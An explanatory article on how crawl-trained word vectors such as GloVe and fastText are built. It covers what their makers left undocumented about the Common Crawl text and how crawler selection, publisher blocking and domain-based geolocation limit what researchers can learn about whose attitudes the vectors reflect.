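# Web-crawl training text of unknown origin and the social meaning of word vectors

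## What word vectors and web crawls are, and what information is missing

A word vector, also called a word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the list from a large body of text, called a corpus, by tracking which other words appear nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so a computer can treat *toad* as close to *frog* without a dictionary. This method assumes that the contexts in which people use a word capture its meaning, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis.

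Word vectors are computed from how people use words, so they reflect more than dictionary meaning. If writers often mention a nationality near words for crime, or a job near words for women, the vectors reflect those associations too, which is why researchers use them to measure attitudes. Many of the most popular sets come from web crawls, which are collections of pages that a program gathers by following links. Nobody kept a reliable record of who wrote those pages or in which country, so a researcher who finds an attitude in such vectors cannot easily tell whose attitude it is.

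### From counts to vectors

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) describes the method behind two of the best-known crawl-trained sets of word vectors. The program counts how often each pair of words in the corpus appears within ten words of each other. A word *d* places away adds 1/*d* to the count, so a direct neighbour adds 1 and a word ten places away adds 0.1. The counts form a very large table X, in which Xᵢⱼ is the count for word *i* with context word *j*.

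In their example, from a corpus of 6 billion tokens (a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark), a word near *ice* was 8.9 times as likely to be *solid* as a word near *steam* was. For *gas*, the ratio was 0.085. It was close to 1 for *water*, which is related to both, and for *fashion*, which is related to neither. So these ratios already contain some of what English speakers know about ice and steam.

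The next step is to fit vectors that reproduce the table. Every word starts with random numbers, typically 300 of them, plus one extra number, a bias, that absorbs how common the word is. The program then adjusts all of these until, as nearly as possible,

wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + dⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the vector of word *i*, cⱼ is the vector of word *j* in its role as context, and bᵢ and dⱼ are the two biases. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Each word has one vector per role, and the published vector is the sum of the two. Subtracting the equation for *steam* with *solid* from the one for *ice* with *solid* cancels the bias of *solid*. The other biases account for how common *ice* and *steam* are, so (w_ice − w_steam) · c_solid should come to about log 8.9, or 2.2. For *gas* the same subtraction gives about −2.5. The difference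 between two word vectors thus works as a scale, here from steam-like to ice-like, and researchers build scales between social groups in the same way.

No set of vectors fits every count exactly, so the program gives some errors more weight than others. Pairs with a count of 100 or more get full weight. A pair with a lower count X gets a weight of (X/100)^¾, which is about 3% of full weight for a count of 1, and pairs that never occur get none. A habit of speech that only a handful of pages share therefore has very little effect on the vectors.

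Each count in the table is a sum over the whole corpus, so the table does not record which pages or writers contributed to it. Suppose, as an invented example, that *fish* appears near *chips* in 40 of every 100 mentions on British pages and in 2 of every 100 on American pages, and that the corpus has nine American mentions for each British one. The pooled rate is 5.8 in 100, which describes neither country. No analysis of the finished vectors will recover the two separate rates. Recovering them requires the original pages and knowledge of where each one came from.

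Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, used a different program, Facebook's fastText. It moves through the text without building a table, adjusting the vectors so that the words around a position predict the word in it. It can also learn vectors for short strings of letters and add them to the vector of any word that contains them, which helps with rare and misspelled words. It still pools everyone's sentences into a single vector for each word.

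To compare two words, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The formula divides the dot product by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If each word had two numbers instead of 300, *tea* might be (3, 4), *coffee* (4, 3) and *gravel* (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The dot product of *tea* and *coffee* is 12 + 12 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The dot product of *tea* and *gravel* is 12 − 12 = 0, so their similarity is 0. Doubling *tea* to (6, 8) would change neither similarity, because only direction matters. Similarity ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

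A word's nearest neighbours by this measure can give a quick impression of the corpus. fastText's download page, *Word vectors for 157 languages*, includes a sample query for *hello* in a set of vectors that Facebook trained on Wikipedia and a web crawl. The closest entries are *heyyyy* (0.78) and *hellow* (0.77), with *hullo* and *Hiiiii* further down. Some of the similarity comes from shared letter strings, but spellings like *heyyyy* probably came from the web crawl rather than Wikipedia.

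### The crawl and the vectors made from it

Most public web corpora start from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that gives away dated collections of web pages, called snapshots. Its crawler selects the pages by its own rules. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a recent snapshot of 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, fetched between 2 and 18 June. Training vectors on this much text is cumbersome, as Mikolov and colleagues observe, so most people download a finished set and depend on what its makers recorded about the text.

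GloVe's documentation gives very little information about its Common Crawl training text. Pennington and colleagues trained one set of vectors on 42 billion tokens, which they lowercased. They mention the larger set, trained on 840 billion tokens, only in a footnote, to show that the method scales. They do not name a crawl snapshot for either set, explain how they separated English from other languages, or say whether they removed duplicate pages. The Stanford NLP Group's download page adds the vocabulary sizes and the date of GloVe's original release, August 2014. The text is therefore from 2014 or earlier, but the documentation gives no closer date.

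Eleven years later, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), one of whom co-created GloVe, wrote in *A New Pair of GloVes* that the original release did not carefully document which versions of the data were used or how the text was prepared. They trained replacements and described them in detail. Facebook's word vectors are documented better than the original GloVe vectors but less thoroughly than the replacements. Mikolov and colleagues describe the English set, and Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) describe the multilingual set in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*.

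| Vector set | Date of the text | Size | Cleaning the makers describe | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe 42B (2014) | Unknown | 42 billion tokens | Lowercase | Snapshot, language filter, duplicates |
| GloVe 840B (2014) | Unknown | 840 billion tokens | Capitals kept | Snapshot, language filter, duplicates |
| fastText English (2017) | May 2017 | 630 billion words | English only; "low quality" pages out; duplicate sentences out | What counted as low quality |
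| fastText 157 languages (2018) | May 2017, plus Wikipedia of September 2017 | 1.9 billion (Hindi) to 103 billion (Russian) crawl tokens in the twelve languages with published counts | Lines over 100 characters, with a language score of at least 0.8; duplicate lines out | Which sites remained |
| GloVe Dolma (2025) | Up to 2023 | 220 billion tokens | Lowercase; share of each source | Which sites remained |

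None of the makers give any information about where the authors lived.

Knowing a crawl's date lets readers inspect the training text, because Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots online. Anyone can download the May 2017 crawl and look at the pages both fastText sets came from, but nobody knows which snapshot to open for GloVe's 2014 sets. The date also limits what the vectors can contain, so the 2014 sets have no vector for *covid*.

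A reader who knows the snapshot still can't tell which pages survived the cleaning. Mikolov and colleagues selected English pages and discarded poor ones with a unigram language model, which scores a text by how common each of its words is in some reference text. They don't name the cut-off or the reference text, which determines whose vocabulary counts as normal. The size of the training text is also slightly uncertain, because the paper gives 630 billion words and the download page, fastText's *English word vectors*, gives 600 billion tokens.

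An outsider could come closer to rebuilding the 157-language sets. Grave and colleagues started with about 24 terabytes of text and ran language identification, software that guesses which language a text is in, on each line separately. They had trained it on Wikipedia and on Tatoeba, a website of example sentences. They published their cut-offs and said they would also release the software. They then removed duplicate lines, which cut the crawl text by 37%. This improves the vectors but further weakens the link between text and place, because a sentence that appeared on a hundred sites in ten countries now counts at most once and can't be correctly labeled with any single country.

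Their counts also show that the amount of web text in a language is a poor guide to its number of speakers. After cleaning, the crawl contained 6.1 billion tokens of Finnish, which has around five million speakers, and 1.9 billion tokens of Hindi, which has hundreds of millions. The same comparison can't be made between English speakers in different places, because a language filter groups text from Lagos, Delhi and Ohio together.

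The 2025 GloVe sets are better documented, but some information is still missing. Carlson and colleagues give file names, software versions and random seeds. For their crawl-based set they took part of Dolma, an open corpus for training language models: 87.2 billion tokens of Common Crawl pages, 60 billion from C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages that ends in 2019), 68.9 billion from the discussion site Reddit and 2.3 billion from the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg. Reddit users, whose identities are unknown, therefore wrote nearly a third of it. The companion set without crawl text combines the Wikipedia of July 2024 with two copies of Gigaword, a collection of English newswire from 1994 to 2010. Gigaword makes up about 74% of that corpus, so most of the text behind these "2024" vectors is at least fourteen years older than the label and comes from between four and seven news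 outlets. Users can work this out from the documentation, which they can't do for the 42-billion-token set.

### What a crawl record contains

The missing information may be absent from the raw crawl too, rather than dropped by the makers of the vectors. *Get Started*, Common Crawl's guide for new users, reproduces a sample record of the English Wikipedia page on Saturn, fetched on 30 November 2024. The record contains the web address, the time of the fetch to the second, the server's IP address, the server's response with a status code and a language label, and the page itself.

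Common Crawl distributes each page in three forms. WARC files contain the full record. WAT files contain data computed from it, such as the page's title, links and descriptive tags. WET files, which Grave and colleagues used, contain the plain text under a short header. In the WET version of the Saturn page, the header gives the URL, the date and an automatic guess at the language, but omits the server's IP address. The text opens with "Jump to content", "Main menu" and "move to sidebar", so some of the text that goes into a corpus is menu text unrelated to Saturn.

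No field in any of these files identifies the author or gives their country, age, gender or first language. A page may have a byline in its text, and some publishers put a name in the descriptive tags, but many pages have neither, and a name doesn't establish the author's country. *Accessing WARC files via SQL* (Nagel, 2019) presented a searchable index for Common Crawl that lets users select pages by properties such as content language and file type. The index uses the same records, so it can't select pages by properties that nobody recorded.

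### Four places that a page can belong to

"Where a web page is from" can mean at least four things, and the Saturn page has a different sort of answer for each.

Its server is in Ashburn, Virginia, since the machine's name in the record includes *eqiad*, Wikimedia's code for its data centre there. Its publisher, the Wikimedia Foundation, is based in San Francisco. Its authors are volunteers who may live anywhere with an internet connection, and the record contains no information about them. The text is about another planet.

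The server's response in the record also includes a cookie with the value "US:VA:Ashburn" and a pair of map coordinates. These appear to give the location of the visitor, Common Crawl's crawler, but a hasty reader could mistake them for the page's own location.

Other pages are hard to locate for different reasons. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) shows the record of a basketball page at 102jamzorlando.cbslocal.com. A human reader can see Orlando in the address, but a program that looks for a country-code domain, such as .nz for New Zealand, finds only .com. A dataset preview on Hugging Face, a site where people share data and models, includes a February 2017 record of a page on Blogspot, Google's blogging service. The IP address in that record belongs to the host, so it would not help locate the blogger.

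These distinctions matter because each of the usual tools identifies only one kind of location. Looking up a server's internet address locates the server. A country-code domain roughly indicates where the publisher is. Geoparsing, which finds place names in a text and matches them to a map, identifies the place the text is about. Judging whose attitudes a set of vectors reflects requires author geography, the places where the writers live or come from. The other three locations are proxies for it, and their accuracy depends on the page. For a local newspaper, all four probably agree. For a London reporter's article about Nigeria on a server in Ireland, geoparsing and the server lookup both give the wrong country for the author.

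### Why researchers still study static vectors

Language models have long since replaced word vectors as the main technology for processing text. They represent a word differently in each sentence, whereas the vectors here are static, so *bank* has the same list of numbers whether the text is about rivers or loans. Carlson and colleagues still see a use for static vectors where data or computing power is limited, and where people want to interpret what a program has learned.

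Word vectors are useful for studying the origin of text mainly because they take little computing to train. Pennington and colleagues needed about 85 minutes to fill the table of counts for 6 billion tokens. They then ran 100 passes of the fitting, at 14 minutes each, for vectors of 300 numbers, so the whole job took about a day on one machine. Mikolov and colleagues trained on their 630 billion words in three days, also on one machine. A university group can therefore repeat the training several times with the same program and settings, changing only the text. The random starting numbers cause some variation between runs on the same text, but any larger difference is due to the change of text.

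The GloVe paper compares vectors trained on Wikipedia with vectors of the same length trained on Gigaword, which was several times larger. The Wikipedia vectors did better on analogies of meaning (*Athens* is to *Greece* as *Berlin* is to what?). The paper says this is likely because many of the questions concern cities and countries, and Wikipedia has an article on most of them. Grave and colleagues compared vectors from Wikipedia alone with vectors from Wikipedia plus the crawl. Adding the crawl raised accuracy on Hindi analogies from 16.1% to 32.1%, but lowered it slightly in German, where Wikipedia was already large. In both cases the content of the text mattered, and more text did not always help. Neither comparison tested the effect of where the text's writers lived.

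Repeating such an experiment with a large language model would cost far more. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point out that training collections are often so large that the people who assemble them can't be sure what they contain. They advise social scientists to begin with small and open models, partly because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, and then nobody can repeat the measurement. Their advice concerns language models, but word vectors also meet it well, because a file of them stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy.

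Social scientists use these files to measure attitudes at a scale that surveys can't easily match. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, tested seven popular sets, three of which come from Common Crawl. He used vector differences, as with *ice* and *steam*, to build scales between social groups, and checked which end 3,623 words labelled positive or negative fell towards. Negative words tended to fall towards the old end of the scale from young to old. Rozado notes that this association might not appear in societies that revere their elders. That could be tested, but not with any of his seven sets, because each pools its writers regardless of where they live.

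## Finding out what the crawl collected

To judge whose attitudes a set of crawl-trained word vectors contains, researchers first need to know how Common Crawl picks its pages. A page the crawler never fetched can't influence the vectors, however carefully someone cleans the text afterwards.

For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023 and found that the staff reject the common view of the archive as a copy of the internet. The engineer said the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses he knows to exist. The director called it an "academic sampling of the web".

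Gil Elbaz founded the organisation in 2007 after leaving Google, where he had begun to worry that one company's data would give it a monopoly on innovation. He wanted small firms and researchers to have web data too, and training AI was never the mission. The staff remove spam but keep other objectionable pages, since somebody may want to study them. The archive's contents therefore depend mostly on how the crawler selects pages, as Baack points out.

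### How a page gets in

A crawler starts from a list of known addresses, called seeds. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a talk by the project's engineer, describes three periods in how Common Crawl chose its seeds. From 2008 to 2012 it ranked pages itself using PageRank, a score based on links. From 2013 it relied on outside lists, mainly from the search engine blekko, which donated its ranking data on 140 million sites. Since 2017 it has found and ranked its own addresses.

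The switch to donated lists had a large effect, visible in Common Crawl's yearly counts of pages by address ending. The table gives percentages of all pages, with country endings grouped by continent. Most of the remaining pages have .org, .edu or similar endings.

| Year | .com and .net | Europe | Asia | South America | Oceania | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 61.3 | 22.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
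| 2013 | 76.4 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 2014 | 76.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 60.8 | 21.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2021 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 50.0 | 28.2 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2026 (early) | 45.0 | 29.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Address endings are only a rough guide to country, but Russia's .ru fell from 1.71% of pages in 2012 to 0.06% in 2013, then reached 5.30% by 2017. The Russian web itself did not change that much, so the swing reflects which pages the crawl collected. Between 2012 and 2013, Japan's .jp lost 86% of its share, Germany's .de 76%, Britain's .uk 42% and Australia's .au 36%. Of these countries, the non-English-speaking ones lost the most.

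Next, the crawler has to find new addresses. One month's pages contain over 500 billion links to more than 25 billion different addresses, and the crawler described in Nagel's talk fetched about 3 billion. It drew candidates from three places: about 4 billion links from the previous crawl, 1.5 billion from a quick one-day crawl that started at 40 million homepages, and 4 billion from sitemaps, files in which a site lists its own pages. When Behrendt (2022), in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, asked the project's mailing list about gaps in the crawl, Nagel replied that sitemaps supplied addresses for about 12 million of the more than 30 million domains the crawler visited.

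This process misses sites that have no sitemap and no incoming links. Judging from the method, these are probably new sites and those of small communities that other sites rarely link to. Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to send in addresses, and Vaughan (2025) counted over 4,700 from 67 people. That is very few compared with a list of billions, but one good address can lead the crawler to many more pages.

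Because there are far more candidates than the crawler can fetch, Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality. The score of a domain *x* is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where the sum runs over all other domains *y*, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A domain that links directly to *x* adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and one with no route to *x* adds nothing. Suppose a parish website in Lagos has a link from one local directory, and ten other sites link to that directory. Its score is 1 + 10 × ½ = 6. A parish website in Ohio with a link from one national newspaper, to which 10,000 sites link, scores 5,001. The quality of the writing and the number of parishioners make no difference. (Both parishes are invented.)

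Baack argues that this ranking makes the crawl less likely to include pages from "digitally marginalized communities". The argument is sound, but he did not measure the size of the effect, which would be hard to do. In Behrendt's thread, Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, wished for an independent test of whether the ranking works well. Nagel had compared the ranking with other public rankings and felt unable to say which was better.

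Rank also determines how much of each site the crawler may take. Under the 2022 limits that Nagel reports, a top domain could supply up to 35 million addresses, and a domain ranked below 64 million, or one new to the crawler, up to 1,000. A low-ranked local newspaper with 50,000 articles could therefore have at most 2% of them in a crawl. Personal blogs are affected by a separate limit, which allowed even a top domain to supply pages from only 500,000 subdomains. Google's blogspot.com ranked 24th in 2021 and had nearly 5.2 million known subdomains, usually one per blog, so any one crawl would have to leave out at least nine in ten of those blogs. It is not known which bloggers the limits exclude.

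The crawler then requests the page from a data centre in Northern Virginia. Its requests state a preference for US English, so a site with several versions may return its English or American one. Distance also affects how long a page takes to fetch. Nagel's figures for fetching 100 KiB (about 100,000 characters of plain English text) are 651 milliseconds for .us addresses, 877 for India's .in, 1,539 for Indonesia's .id and 1,838 for China's .cn. He lists both the language preference and the distance as reasons English is "potentially" overrepresented. His figures don't measure how many pages from Indonesia or China the crawl misses because of these delays.

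Before fetching anything, the crawler reads the site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner lists what crawlers may and may not fetch. Crawlers can ignore these rules, but Common Crawl follows them. Nagel gives the example of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose default rules exclude its comment threads, so a crawler that follows them collects the journalists' articles but not the readers' comments. According to Baack, Facebook and other big social networks have blocked Common Crawl for years.

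Crawls miss pages behind a login because a crawler without an account receives only the login form. This probably excludes a great deal of ordinary people's writing, especially in countries where most people came online through phone apps and messaging groups rather than websites. This is an inference, since outsiders can't count pages they can't open.

Site owners also keep pages out of the crawl with legal demands and "bot defenses". Unlike robots.txt, these are not publicly visible, according to Common Crawl's announcement of a seminar at Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute.

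A mistake can remove much of a country's web from a crawl. Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded* explains that a faulty setting, in place from 22 September 2022 to 27 October 2023, blocked addresses ending in .co.uk, .com.au, .com.br, .co.za, .co.nz, .com.mx and 17 other endings. In the yearly counts, the .uk share fell from 2.38% in 2021 to 0.77% in 2023 and then recovered to 2.09% in 2024, while Brazil's .br went from 1.40% to 0.49% and back to 1.41%. The staff took 13 months to find this error in a heavily used public archive, so smaller errors affecting countries that get less attention could easily have escaped notice.

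### What a recent snapshot contains

Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes 2.20 billion pages fetched between 6 and 19 November. The pages came from 41.2 million hosts and 34.2 million registered domains (news.example.org is a host, and example.org is the domain it belongs to). About 768 million of the page addresses, or 35%, were new to the archive.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. In its figures, English accounts for 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers. Dividing page share by speaker share gives 2.3 for English, 3.6 for German and 3.7 for Japanese, so English is not the most overrepresented language by this measure. The ratio is 0.4 for Chinese and less than 0.2 for Arabic. English's share of pages has changed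 little, with Nagel's yearly figures for 2018 to 2022 ranging from 43% to 47%.

The share of English depends on how one counts pages in more than one language, since the language detector can assign up to three languages to a page. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) classes 35.9% of the pages it could use from the August 2026 snapshot as English only, 37.3% as containing no English and 25.0% as a mixture of English and something else. Counting the mixed pages as English raises its share to about 61%. A person choosing text for English vectors has to decide what to do with these pages, which may contain much of the English from multilingual countries.

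The figures by address ending are starker. In Common Crawl's count for March 2025, New Zealand's .nz had 6.5 million pages and Nigeria's .ng had 1.6 million, though Nigeria has more than forty times as many people. India's .in had 17.9 million, while Germany's .de had 103 million. Many Nigerian and Indian sites use .com, so the real gaps may be smaller, but these counts can't show by how much.

Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged, based on its own statistics, that its data "has always been biased towards English content". In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) said that representing overlooked languages better was a growing focus. The engineer told Baack that the crawl is "reasonably representative", but the staff could not say in what way it represents the web.

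Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) offers some support for the engineer's view. It compares the pages behind a random sample of a billion tokens from a 2025 snapshot with the million sites that Chrome users visit most. English is the main language of 50.5% of the most-visited sites, followed by Japanese (6.2%) and Spanish (6.0%). The crawl looked much like the popular web, but with more German and less pornography.

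This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that the list has far too little Chinese because few people in mainland China use Chrome. English's share of the popular web is also disputed. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026), from a group that studies language diversity online, puts English at only 22% on another list of the million most visited sites, after allowing for sites that exist in several languages. If that is right, the share of English in Common Crawl is about twice that of the popular web. A list of popular sites also shows which sites people read, and the writers may live far from those readers. For example, an Indian reader of an American site adds to its popularity without contributing any text.

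### What an estimate of coverage means

No one can calculate what share of the web a snapshot captures, because the web has no definite size. Servers create many pages on request, and Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh told Behrendt that there is no "entire" web to compare a snapshot with.

Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, ask the narrower question of how many pages a crawler collected out of those it could have collected under its own rules. They adapt a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and checks how many of them turn up in the next catch. If half do, the second catch probably took about half of the fish in the pond. Here the pages in the first snapshot are the marked fish, and a later snapshot is the second catch.

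Web pages also disappear between snapshots, so the method needs at least three. Suppose each snapshot has 1,000 pages. Of the pages in the first, 400 appear again in the second and 320 in the third. The overlap shrinks by a factor of 320/400 = 0.8 per step, so about 80% of pages survive from one snapshot to the next. Working backwards, two snapshots taken on the same day would have shared 400/0.8 = 500 pages. Each snapshot therefore captures about half of the reachable pages, and there are about 2,000 of them. In general, the expected overlap after *t* steps is

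g(t) = c · αᵗ

where c is the coverage (0.5 here) and α is the share that survives each step (0.8).

Paris and colleagues applied this to the German Academic Web, a separate archive whose crawls start from the sites of about 150 German universities. Using 15 half-yearly crawls, they estimated that coverage was 46% and that 27% of addresses disappeared each year. The coverage figure does not apply to Common Crawl.

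The calculation assumes that each snapshot is a random draw, but Common Crawl's crawler keeps returning to high-ranked domains, which inflates the estimate of coverage. Suppose a crawler takes the same 300 pages every time and draws another 700 at random from 7,000 others, and that no pages disappear. Any two snapshots would share the 300 pages and about 70 of the others, or 37% of each snapshot. The calculation would give 37% coverage, but each snapshot would actually contain 1,000 of the 7,300 pages, or 14%.

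Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, deal with this by adding a permanent core κ to the model:

g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) · c · αᵗ

All three work for Common Crawl. They fitted the model to 51 of its snapshots from 2020 to 2025, counting domains instead of pages, and also checked it against the number of new addresses that turn up as snapshots accumulate. About 40% of the domains behave like a core that the crawler captures every time. They estimate the coverage per snapshot, c, at about 0.78. The two kinds of evidence still give somewhat different results for the changing part, which suggests that it isn't uniform either.

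The coverage of 0.78 is measured only over the domains that the crawler's own rules allow it to draw on, so it doesn't mean that Common Crawl has most of the web. Sites that the crawler can never discover aren't in that population, so missing them doesn't lower the coverage. Each domain also counts once, whether the crawler took one page from it or a million.

A coverage figure also doesn't show whose domains are in the snapshot. If 900 of 1,000 reachable domains are American and 100 are Kenyan, a crawl with 702 American and 78 Kenyan domains has 78% coverage, and so does one with 775 American and 5 Kenyan domains. Telling them apart requires a separate count for each country. Registries have complete lists of the domains under their country endings, but Sommese, van Rijswijk-Deij and Jonker (2023) say that getting access to these lists is laborious and sometimes impossible. They compared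 the complete lists for 19 endings with domains from Common Crawl and other public records.

### What blocking by publishers changes

Few sites asked Common Crawl not to crawl them before August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler would respect robots.txt and publishers began to block AI companies. Many publishers also blocked Common Crawl, because those companies train on its archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by September 2025, 9.5% of the million most visited sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler.

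Blocking rates vary with a news site's accuracy and political slant. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets against the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades outlets on both. Of the outlets rated high for factual accuracy, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Among politically neutral outlets, 58.0% blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

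Those figures are for OpenAI's crawler. The paper also compares about 15,000 sites, sorted by the politics of the Americans who shared them on Twitter. Among sites with mixed audiences, 18.5% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7% of sites with strongly partisan audiences. The paper reports similar results for Common Crawl's crawler. In September 2022, before the wave of blocking, the two groups had blocked Common Crawl at about the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0%.

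Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that in FineWeb, a cleaned English training corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They don't claim that blocking caused the rise. Elsewhere in the paper they give much larger increases, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

A shift of this kind would change which words occur together, and therefore change the vectors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined word pairs in five million sentences each from left-wing, right-wing and balanced sites. Compared with balanced text, *immigrant* appeared unusually often in the same sentence as *illegal*, *border* and *Trump* on the right-wing sites, and as *Republicans*, *border* and *detention* on the left-wing ones. If balanced sites withdraw from the crawl, the vector for *immigrant* trained on the combined text moves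 towards the partisan ones, even if no writer's views have changed.

The paper doesn't break down blocking by country, and its audience scale is based on US voter records, so it can't show whether Kenyan newspapers block more or less than American ones. The blocking didn't affect the vectors from 2014 and 2017, because their makers had collected the text years earlier. But it matters for anyone who trains new vectors on a recent snapshot and compares them with the old ones, because some of the difference will come from which sites have withdrawn from the crawl.

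### Checking a particular set of vectors

The first thing to look for is the snapshot's label, which gives the year and the week. CC-MAIN-2026-47, for example, refers to week 47 of 2026, which is in November. If the makers give only a month, Common Crawl's list of releases has the label.

The label determines which statistics are available. Counts by address ending go back to 2009, and Common Crawl has size figures for each snapshot since 2013. Language counts start with CC-MAIN-2018-39, when Common Crawl added its language field. For an older snapshot, the reader has to run language identification on the plain-text files. All of these figures describe the snapshot before filtering. An English-only set will have lost most of the .de and .jp pages, so the country shares in the table above will differ from those in the text used to train the vectors.

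We can learn quite a lot from this check about the two fastText sets because we know they date from May 2017. In that year, 21.5% of pages had European domain endings, 5.1% had Asian ones and 0.3% had African ones.

The missing crawl label is a serious gap for GloVe's 2014 sets, because users can't tell whether the text came from the 2012 crawl or a 2014 one. Pages with European domain endings made up 22.8% of the 2012 crawl but only 5.0% of the 2014 one, a difference that matters to anyone using these vectors to study European attitudes.

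The 2025 GloVe set built on Dolma includes crawl text from as late as 2023, so it is worth checking whether any of it comes from the snapshots between CC-MAIN-2022-40 and CC-MAIN-2023-40, when the faulty setting excluded .co.uk, .com.au, .co.za and other domains. Those domains belong to countries where many people write in English, so the loss would affect the text even after filtering for English.

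## Assigning a country to web pages

Every country share in the previous section came from web address endings, which Common Crawl counts for each snapshot. Researchers who have the pages can also look up where the server is located, search the text for place names, or check which variety of English the writer used. These methods cover very different shares of the web and often assign the same page to different countries.

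### Country-code domains

The ending of a web address is the easiest evidence to collect, since a program can read it without opening the page. *Mapping Languages* (Dunn, 2020) uses it to build the Corpus of Global Language Use from every Common Crawl snapshot between March 2014 and June 2019. It counts a page on a .ca site as Canadian and discards pages under .com and other endings that belong to no country. It also discards pages under .io, .tv, .ai, .fm and a few others, which officially belong to a country or territory but which people everywhere buy because they look good in a name.

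The program then splits each page into paragraphs and drops menus and error messages. It also drops any paragraph that appears on more than one site in the same month, because a widely shared article doesn't represent the language of one place. Software identifies the language of what remains. From 147 billion pages, Dunn obtained about 423 billion words, covering 158 countries and 148 languages with at least a million words each.

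Dunn (2019), in *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages*, assumes that a .ca page comes from Canada, but not that its writer was born there or speaks a Canadian dialect. Dunn writes that a page's author "may be unknowable".

The share of pages this method can place depends on the year of the crawl. In Common Crawl's March 2025 snapshot, about 42% of addresses ended in a country code. Adding up the continents' shares for each year gives 30% in 2012, 8% in 2014, 31% in 2017 and 45% in early 2026. The method therefore leaves more than two thirds of pages without a country in the 2017 crawl behind the fastText vectors, and more than nine tenths in a 2014 crawl. The share it can place is probably even lower after filtering for English.

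Dropping .com pages skews the sample by country, because it discards about twice as large a share of sites on US servers as of sites on German servers. According to W3Techs' *Usage of .com as top level domain broken down by server locations* (2026), 61.5% of websites on US servers use .com, compared with 48.4% on Japanese servers and 31.7% on German ones.

Americans also make little use of their own ending, .us. The March 2025 snapshot has 5.0 million .us pages, fewer than New Zealand's .nz has and only about a quarter more than the 4.0 million under .ee, the ending for Estonia, a country of 1.4 million people. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) gives Estonia as its example of over-representation and the United States as its example of under-representation. In the earlier version of the corpus, which Dunn used in 2019, North America supplied 1.4% of the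 words but had 4.8% of the world's population.

The much larger version from *Mapping Languages* gives North America 12.2%. Dunn attributes the changes between versions to better collection and a higher cap on the number of pages per country, so a country's share partly reflects the cap. In this version, Western Europe has 33.7% of the words and 5.7% of the world's people, while South Asia has about 3.5% of the words and 23% of the people. The number of words per country has a correlation of 0.43 with population. Multiplying each population by the share of people online and by income per person raises the correlation to 0.57, which still accounts for only about a third of the variation. Researchers can correct for these imbalances by sampling in proportion to population, as the later GeoWAC corpora do.

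The total for Southern Africa looks like a processing fault. It fell from 59 million words to 27 million between the two versions, while the corpus as a whole grew 25-fold. The crawl did contain South African text. South Africa's .co.za ranks sixteenth among domain endings by the amount of text supplied to C4, the cleaned English corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot, according to Dodge, Sap and colleagues in *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus*.

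The same list includes endings that companies sell worldwide. Colombia's .co, popular as a short form of .com, is fifteenth, ahead of .co.za, .us, Ireland's .ie and New Zealand's .co.nz. Since Colombians mostly write in Spanish, most of this English text probably has nothing to do with Colombia. The ending .tk, which ranks just above .co, belongs to Tokelau, a Pacific territory of about 1,500 people. Dunn's papers don't name .co among the excluded endings, and anyone who reuses the method should check how their own list treats it.

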